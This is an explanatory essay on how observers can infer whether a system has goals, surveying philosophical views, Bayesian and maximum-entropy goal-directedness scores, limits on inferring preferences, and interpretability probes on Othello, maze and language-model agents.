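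There would be a serious problem only if it mattered whether the Martians themselves had intentions. The interpreter would then first have to find out whether they were thinkers or puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians, and so on.

Dennett seems to take this kind of example seriously. In a reply that Stich quotes, he allows that we might discover some people are "organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians", and that this would upset our beliefs about them. Stich points out that the discovery should make no difference to a pure interpretationist, because the puppets would be as predictable as ever. If even Dennett hesitates, the pure view probably does not match what people ordinarily mean by having a desire.

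A more practical reason for looking inside came up in a discussion of AI systems. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) proposes that people stop arguing about whether these systems will be agents and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat them as agents, given the information available. In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that success in treating a system as an agent in the situations observed so far gives no reason to expect the same success in very different ones. jbkjr replied that observers can insist on attributions that also predict behaviour in new situations, but agreed that finding them would require assumptions about what causes the behaviour.

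## Calculating whether goals or mechanism explain a system better

Dennett asked whether attributing desires to a system gives an observer predictions they could not otherwise get. Bennett asked whether a desire unifies behaviour that no single mechanism covers. Neither quantified the answer, but computer scientists have since tried to. They start from a record of what a system did in each situation, and calculate either the probability that it pursues goals or how strongly its behaviour points towards a goal.

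### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing what a system does. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is colder than the setting, heat it" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". For one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, it is much simpler to say that the network wants to win than to list all its weights, even though it only reacts to the current position.

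The observer does not know in advance which rule or which goal to try, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, meaning a weighted average over many candidates. Let $D$ be the probability that the mixture of devices gives to the actions the system actually took, and $G$ the probability that the mixture of goal-seekers gives to them. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

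$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{G}{G+D}$$

The goal side is a sum over candidate goals, $G=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u$, where $w_u$ is the weight of goal $u$ and $\pi_u$ is the probability of the observed actions if the system is pursuing $u$. To find $\pi_u$, the observer first works out which actions would be best for $u$ in each situation. The system need not be perfect. At each step it takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the observer treats every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over those values gives

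$$\pi_u=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}\ \prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{b_t}\ \prod_{\text{other}}\frac{1}{A-b_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action, $A$ is the number of available actions, and $b_t$ is the number of actions that tie for best at step $t$. The first product runs over the steps on which the system took a best action, and the second runs over the rest.

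In principle the device side can include every rule that a computer could follow, with a weight that halves for each extra bit in the rule's program. For their experiments Orseau and colleagues use something simpler. They sort the steps into contexts and let the device side learn, separately for each context, how often each action occurs:

$$D=\prod_c\frac{(A-1)!\ \prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}$$

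$T_c$ is the number of steps in context $c$, and $T_{c,i}$ is the number of those steps on which the system took action $i$.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has four possible actions, the observer has four candidate goals with equal weights, and the system takes ten steps, each of which is the only best action for the same goal. For that goal, $\pi_u$ is 1/11, the product of the chances the goal side gives the best action at each step: 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and so on up to 10/11. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives a $G$ of at least 1/44, or about 0.023.

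We say "at least" because this calculation leaves out the other three goals, which can only add to $G$. They add almost nothing if the best actions for them were different at every step. If the same ten steps are uniquely best for all four goals, perhaps because all four lie at the end of one corridor, $G$ rises to 1/11.

The device side, $D$, depends on how varied the behaviour was. If the system repeated one action ten times in a single context, $D$ is $3!\times10!/13!$, or about 0.0035, and the probability that the system is an agent is about 87%. If the ten steps instead fall into five contexts, with two identical actions in each, every context contributes $3!\times2!/5!$, or 1/10. $D$ is then only 0.00001, and the probability that the system is an agent exceeds 99.9%. The device explanation must be fitted separately to each context, while a single goal covers all five. This is close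 to a numerical version of Bennett's unity condition.

But Bennett would not attribute a desire to his tentacle-waving animal on the evidence of a single context, whereas the formula already gives the agent reading a probability of 87% after ten steps. After a hundred identical steps in one context, $G$ is at least 1/404 and $D$ is about 0.000006, so a wind-up toy that rolled down a long corridor towards a balloon would count as an agent with a probability of 99.8%. $D$ is lower because its calculation has to infer from the steps which of four actions the toy favours, whereas the calculation of $G$ starts with the observer's list of goals, which includes the right balloon. An observer who suspected that it was a wind-up toy would learn more by moving the balloon than by watching for longer.

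### Balloons on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. The candidate goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. There were 24 contexts, each defined by what was in the square ahead and which way the triangle had last moved. The table gives the penalty for each description, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's moves. A lower penalty is better, and a difference of one point changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

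| Path of the triangle | Device penalty | Goal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

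The straight run favours the agent reading by more than 900 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because the balloon is so hard to reach that simple reactions would rarely get a system there. The change of direction counts as agent-like only because the researchers allowed the goal to switch partway. With a single fixed goal, the penalty is 92.14 and the device description is favoured instead.

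The random path shows why the penalties matter as well as the final probability. Guessing among four actions a hundred times gives a penalty of 138.6, so both descriptions did worse than guessing. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because agents and devices are the only options it includes.

### Goals of physical objects

The grid experiments assume that the observer already knows where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a world of cells like the Game of Life. The aim was to make precise an ethical theory on which everyone's preferences count, and for that one has to find the preferences in the physics. For any pattern of cells $s$ and any utility function $u$, which assigns a value to each possible history of the world, Bayes' rule gives

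$$P(u\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}$$

$P(u)$ is higher for simpler utility functions. $P(s\mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise $u$ would have put that pattern there at that time. If many other patterns would have served $u$ just as well, the chance of choosing this one is small. That is why a stone does not count as wanting entropy to increase, even though entropy increases around it.

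Oesterheld accepts that there may be no such chooser, and equates what an object wants with what it would be for if there were one. This fits a thermostat better than a person. It also blurs the distinction between an object's desires and its chooser's. Someone who wanted water might well choose to leave a slip of paper saying "I want water", but the desire would be the writer's, not the slip's.

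### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, compared with guessing at random. They do not set goals against a rival mechanism. For a given utility function $U$, they consider every average level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, they find the behaviour that is as random as possible while still achieving it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The score is the predictive success of whichever of these models fits best:

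$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\pi'$ ranges over the models, the sum runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. For example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short track, with cheese at the left or right end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives an 80% probability to the mouse going towards the cheese, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random averages −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

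Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system cannot affect. If the observer does not know the goal, they can search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. An agent that behaved perfectly now scored lower for its actual goal, because more ways of behaving achieved it. But the search for an unknown goal still gave a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

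An easily satisfied desire is therefore hard to detect, and an observer may mistake it for one that is harder to satisfy. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, so a system with a low score may still have one.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest a score that is meant to be easier to compute. They estimate how likely a behaviour is to result from picking a set of rewards at random and finding a nearly optimal way to collect them. They then compare this with the chance of getting the same behaviour by picking one at random. In small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether the system chose actions that left it where it was. By that clue alone, an animal that wanted to stay in place would seem to have no goals.

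### Reading beliefs into internal states

An observer can calculate all of these scores without examining the system's internals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead assume that the observer knows exactly how the system's internal states change, and ask whether those states could be beliefs. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly and has to infer it from its inputs.

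Their account builds on earlier work by Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor, who proposed a test for whether internal states can be read as beliefs. The observer assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities about an imagined outside world. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's probabilities match those obtained by updating the old state's probabilities on that input with Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo add a goal by also requiring that the machine's output in every state be the best action for some fixed set of rewards, given the beliefs assigned to that state.

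The internal state of one of their machines is a single number between 0 and 1, which the observer can interpret as the machine's confidence that a hidden condition holds. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. An ideal agent with those beliefs and a certain set of rewards would act in exactly the same way.

The test gives a yes or no instead of a score, and a system that updated its beliefs only approximately would fail. A machine with false beliefs can pass. Most importantly for desire, the internal states stand only for beliefs. The rewards are part of the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives them. A machine could therefore pass without having anything inside it that stands for what it wants, which would satisfy an interpretationist but not a representationalist.

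### Priors and lists of goals

The 87% in the worked example depends on what the observer assumed before looking. An observer who initially thought that only one system in ten was an agent would end up at 42%. One who kept equal odds but had 400 candidate goals, only one of which fitted, would end up at 6%. The result for five contexts is much more stable. The same two observers would end up at 99.6% and 96%, so varied behaviour can outweigh a good deal of disagreement about starting assumptions.

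Leaving a goal off the list can also bias the result against the goal description. When the triangle followed the walls, it could have been described as wanting to avoid them, but the only goals on the list were balloons. The device description might have been better even with wall avoidance on the list, since "turn right at a wall" is very simple, but the comparison didn't test that.

A longer list of candidate goals and beliefs is not always better. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that any behaviour with no randomness in it is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. Their proof supposes the system believes that doing anything else would end all hope of success. Dennett's lectern example raises the same problem. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, but note that anyone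 who hopes to detect agents from behaviour needs some way to exclude it.

The obvious approach is to give complicated goals less weight, but the result also depends on what else the observer penalises. If the device explanations include every computable rule and are penalised only for program length, some of them are themselves programs that plan towards goals, so device explanations can never score much worse than goal explanations. If slow programs are penalised too, Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may start to look like an agent, because goal explanations aren't penalised for the time planning takes. They suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how much more.

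### Why simplicity does not reveal preferences

Even if a system is clearly an agent, its behaviour may not reveal what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to separate this behaviour, $\pi$, into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

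Any reward function at all can be part of a pair that fits, because there is always a planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. For example, each of these would explain a rat that runs to its water dish:

- The rat wants water and is good at getting it.
- The rat wants to avoid water and always does the opposite of what would help.
- The rat wants nothing, and its planner produces these movements regardless.
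- The rat wants, at each moment, to make exactly the movement it makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair does not single out the first explanation. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying a planner to its reward function yields the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last two explanations need only the behaviour and a few extra lines of program, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The second reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, which adds almost nothing to the program. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

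The paper's further claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones is a conjecture, but the argument for it is plausible, at least for people. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. The sensible explanation has to specify how far this distorted each price, and therefore what each person really wanted to pay, which the behaviour alone does not show.

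People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Lewis's principle of charity, which ruled out the odd reading of Karl and his umbrella, is one such assumption.

Formal scores need such assumptions too, and do not always include enough of them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score of 0.69 as one that always ran towards it. They could fix this by giving a negative score to a system that does worse than chance. The formula for $\pi_u$ has the same weakness when there are only two actions, since always choosing the worse one is as probable as always choosing the better one. Both scores can therefore be high for a system whose real aim is to avoid the outcome in question.

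### Predicting what happens next

Shah worried that the intentional stance might succeed in familiar situations and fail in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this can happen under three generous assumptions: the system always does what it believes is best, the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve, and the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

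Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and for them the first treatment works half the time and the second always works. Now a new drug gives every patient that blood pressure. An observer cannot be sure that the AI will choose the second treatment, even though it seems the obvious choice. The other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure in the data, and the AI may believe that, once the drug had changed it, they would respond to the treatments differently from the 40%. Two sets of beliefs fit everything observed so far and lead to opposite choices.

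Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. When nothing else is known about the individual case, and outcomes have values between 0 and 1, the observer can rule out an action $d^*$ if there is another action $d$ for which

$$E_d[Y\mid z]\,P_d(z)\;>\;E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z)+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $Y$ is the value of the outcome, and $z$ is the condition that the change will impose on everyone. The left side is the least that the system could expect from $d$, and the right side is the most it could expect from $d^*$. The test is easier to pass if $z$ was already common, because there are then fewer cases where the system's beliefs could be anything. Watching the system in several environments also helps. But if the system learns only that something has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule anything out.

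These results concern beliefs, since the observer already knows the goal. If the goal is uncertain too, the observer can infer less. In the medical example, the observer can still learn something from past behaviour if the AI is really pursuing something closely correlated with the patient's health. But if the observer has no idea how the AI's real goal relates to health, past behaviour puts no limit on what the AI might prefer next.

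### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They take the mouse example from MacDermott and colleagues and remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse desperately looking for some gets the same score as one wandering about. They also ask what the mouse's goal was when there was cheese. It might have wanted that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these goals predict the same run along the track.

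With a second mouse, the calculations quickly become unmanageable. If two mice are competing for the cheese and one walks away from it, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do.

Some of these problems have practical answers. An observer can put the cheese back, replace it with a different kind, or feed the mouse first and see whether it still runs. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities for a given task, which helps to separate weak motivation from weak ability. Once an observer has fixed the situation, the variables and the candidate goals, the score is as objective as Dennett's patterns. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures how goal-directed a mouse is.

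### What a high score shows about desire

If the observer has varied the circumstances, a high score is good evidence that a system reliably does what would bring about a certain outcome. On the simplest action-based theory, that is most of what wanting something requires. An interpretationist could accept it too, provided that no rival interpretation did better. The other theories require features that none of these formulas include, such as pleasure, learning from reward, or attention to reasons. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes separate scores for purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. This is closer to the holist's practice of counting several signs, but all five are still features of behaviour, and the proposal explicitly leaves consciousness aside.

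A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Strawson's Weather Watchers hope for sunshine but would score zero, because they can do nothing to bring it about.

A high score also doesn't show whether a system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect one thing only through another, the score for the intermediate thing is at least as high as the score for the final one. If running affects a mouse's hunger only by getting it cheese, the mouse will score at least as high for wanting cheese as for wanting a full stomach, even if it would ignore the cheese when full.

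The score also does not show whose goal it is. In the balloon experiments, the triangle had no program for finding balloons, because an experimenter chose its moves. A goal did explain the triangle's path to the magenta balloon, as calculated, but it was the experimenter's goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects more generally that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency, whatever produces it. Some researchers now combine behavioural tests with a search for the goal inside the model, as in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

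## Finding a representation of the goal inside the system

An observer looking for a goal inside a system can have three levels of access to it. At the lowest level, they see only inputs and outputs, so they can learn at most what the system would do in each situation. At the middle level, they can follow the mechanism step by step, like a programmer running code in which someone has replaced every name with a random string. The programmer can see that one module calls another, but not that the second plans a route. At the highest level, the parts also have correct labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

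Watching a system's behaviour for longer doesn't show which program it runs, because many different programs produce the same behaviour. Even if an observer knows the mechanism, many sets of labels fit it. If two modules both receive observations and both feed into a third, an observer could call either of them "beliefs" and the other "preferences". They could also count almost the whole system as the action selector and label only a wire that carries a signal "preferences". Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help, just as choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour didn't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The observer has to assume something about what preferences are like, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs.

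A system may also have no distinct internal representation of a goal. Its behaviour might depend on thousands of internal quantities, and its "preferences" might be some function of all of them that only observers calculate. An interpretationist could still attribute desires to it, since the patterns Dennett describes need not correspond to particular parts of a system. On a representationalist view, it would have no desires, no matter how well attributing them predicted its behaviour.

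One reply is that preferences often make a system much easier to describe. When two hockey teams switch ends, a description of each team as trying to score in the other's goal needs only one detail changed, while a list of the players' movements has to be rewritten. This is a good reason to expect preferences to be useful to an observer, but a weaker reason to expect the system to have a separate part that stores them. We have to examine a given system to find out whether it has one.

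### When an internal state stands for something

Looking for a representation of the goal is useful only if the observer knows what would count as one. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect conditions from the leading philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about what it represents, affect what the system does, mirror the structure of what it represents, and exist because a process selected it for this job. They add Jerry Fodor's condition that representations should interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.

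Information has an exact definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose a rat's water is equally often in the left and the right dish, so there is one bit of uncertainty about where it is. If a group of brain cells is active when the water is on the left and silent when it is on the right, with errors 10% of the time, then knowing whether the cells are active leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the cells carry 0.53 bits of information about where the water is.

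Almost everything carries information about something else, so requiring a representation to carry information excludes very little. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about which inks the printer had in stock. It represents the streets because its owner can use it to find the way, and because it is part of the mechanism by which they do so. An owner who could use it only to mop up milk would not be using it as a map. Yetman also requires that the information make behaviour robust, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. The behaviour need not be successful, since someone who always held the compass backwards would still be using a map even though they got lost every time.

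The map also illustrates structure, since distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate selection with toads, which have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution preserved this state because it helped toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps the internal connections that reduce a neural network's errors. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this difference matters.

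Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions are necessary. Yetman thinks it is enough that a system uses information to produce robust behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little.

### Why a goal needs more than a detector

A system mostly needs its goal before the outcome has come about, so a representation of the goal has to work like the dial on a thermostat. When the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the dial stands for 20, while nothing about the metal strip that detects the temperature does.

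The world causes a detector's state, whereas a goal state helps to cause the outcome, as a desire to eat ice cream tends to lead to eating ice cream. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Yetman limits the conditions to states with a belief's direction of fit, so an observer who applies them to goals also has to check the direction of causation.

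A representation must also be able to be wrong. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that there is water on the left only if, given that state, water on the left is certain. If a state represented only the information it currently carries, it could never be wrong. Dretske therefore proposed that it represents the information it carried while the animal was learning. If an experimenter later moves the water dish, the state still represents water on the left, which is now false.

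A thirsty rat that finds no water has misrepresented where the water is, not what it wants, so an unfulfilled goal is not a mistake in this sense. An observer should therefore look for both a representation of the situation, such as where the dish is, and a representation of the outcome, such as drinking. Most of the experiments below found the first kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a clearer case of the second in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it composed rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyming word became active before the model had written the line that would end with it.

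### How probes and interventions work

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers can record all of these numbers, called activations, change any of them and rerun the network from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a brain. They have complete access to the mechanism, but they have to work out for themselves what its parts represent.

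A probe is a way of testing a label. To find out whether a network represents, say, the position of a piece on a board, a researcher would:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Note the correct answer for each input, in this case where the piece was.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the answer from the activations alone.
4. Test the classifier on inputs that it did not see during training.
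5. Compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on something less informative, such as the activations of an untrained network.

The classifier does not receive the original input. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. They say that a belief-like state should be accurate, cohere with the system's other such states, work the same way across topics, and guide what the system does. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for goals, because a goal is neither true nor false. A researcher can label the training examples for a belief probe by checking the facts, but to label them for a goal probe, they must already know, or assume, what the system's goal was.

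A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a network that plays a board game and could be storing only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and reconstruct the board from that list, even though nothing in the network represented the board.

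Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations so that the probe's output changes, then let the network finish its calculation and see what it does. If they change the piece's position in the activations and the network produces moves that suit the new position, it was probably using that information.

### The Othello network

The best-known example of both methods is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which studied a small network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns to place discs on an 8 by 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own changes the trapped discs to their own colour. Li and colleagues gave the network lists of moves from 20 million random games and trained it to predict a legal next move. They told it nothing about the rules or even that there was a board. Its top prediction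 was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, had error rates of at least 20%. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% at best. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network.

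Li and colleagues intervened by changing the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out, given the altered board. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain unless something in the network represented the board.

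Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it seemed nonlinear because the earlier probes classified discs by colour. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same difference between how people picture the board and how the network encodes it.

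Even the better description does not cover everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the board representation still changed the moves late in the game, so the network was using it, but probably alongside shortcuts.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's accuracy the input gives away for free. Garg calculates a floor, which is the accuracy a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best possible accuracy given the full input. The score is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

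$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

For Othello, the simple description recorded who had placed each disc and when, but ignored all changes of colour. It got 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for Garg's linear probe for black and white. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 98.6% right and covered 92% of the gap. To anyone who did not know the 80% floor, 74% would have seemed like fair evidence of a board representation.

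Nothing in these experiments suggests that the network wanted anything. It was trained to predict legal moves in random games, not to win, and it represented the current board rather than one it was trying to bring about.

### A network that goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside a network that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict which with 82% accuracy from three distances in the maze, whereas always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time.

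About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each with 16 rows and 16 columns, and 11 of these grids had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these grids affected the mouse's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. They then looked at the most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. This move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When they changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, the mouse often went to the corresponding spot, even though there was no cheese there.

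The experiment meets several of the conditions. The grids carry information about the cheese, their layout mirrors the maze, and changing them redirects the mouse in a way that fits what they seem to represent. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. An observer who had removed these 11 grids and found the mouse still going to the cheese would have been wrong to conclude that the grids did nothing.

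### A language model on a grid

A language model's goal is harder to identify than that of the mouse's network, which had learned one task, because a language model can pursue whatever goal its instructions give it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has made public. They gave it a grid written as text, in which A marked the model's position, G marked the goal, and other symbols marked walls and open spaces. At each step the model reasoned briefly in writing and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

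The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and one of six wall densities, from open to a maze with no circular paths. The researchers made 10 grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the model 10 times on each. They stopped a run once it had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route. The model chose a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It chose one every time on open grids and 67% of the time in the densest mazes.

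Next they changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to success or accuracy. A system that only had a habit of moving up and to the right would have done much worse on some of these versions, so the result is good evidence that the position of the G guided the moves.

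Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. The instructions could also have drawn the model to keys, since they included a long explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening a door. Either way, someone who saw only the moves might think the model had a slight desire for keys.

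### What the probes decoded

The researchers recorded activations just before the model began to reason and just after it finished. For each square, they gave a probe the activations and the square's coordinates and trained it to classify the square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or an open space. With activations from before reasoning, probes with an extra layer were right about 70% of the time overall, and their best result was 75.7%, on 11 by 11 grids. Linear probes were right 39% of the time on the same grids.

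The resulting maps were blurred. The probes correctly labelled 83 to 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but they also labelled some neighbouring squares as goals. Their single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The probes often missed walls.

Other probes estimated the distance to the goal or predicted the model's next ten moves. The move probe had to predict all ten at once so that it could not do the planning itself by working out each move from the one before.

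| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is in each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The exact number of moves to come | 15.7% correct | 18.9% correct |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. For sequences of five moves or more, the probes did better with the activations from before the reasoning, but still not well. They got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the grid towards the choice of the next move. That fits the figures, but the information about the grid may still be present after the reasoning in a form that these probes could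 not read, as happened with the linear probes on the Othello network.

Garg's idea of a floor applies here too. On an 11 by 11 grid, 40 of the 121 squares are border walls, which a probe could identify from their coordinates without any activations, so an overall accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Coordinates alone would be much less help in locating the goal, so the goal results are stronger evidence that the activations contained a map.

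The researchers also used the maps to test whether the model made mistakes because it had the grid wrong, as a person with a bad map can take a wrong turning while trying hard to get home. On average, 58% of the moves that were poor on the real grid were among the best on the decoded map. But there are only four possible moves, and often two of them are equally good, so some of this agreement must be luck. Of the moves that looked poor on the decoded map, 61 to 87% were good on the real grid, depending on its size, so the decoded map was evidently often worse than whatever the model was using. A faulty picture of the grid could account for many of the errors, but these results don't show that it did.

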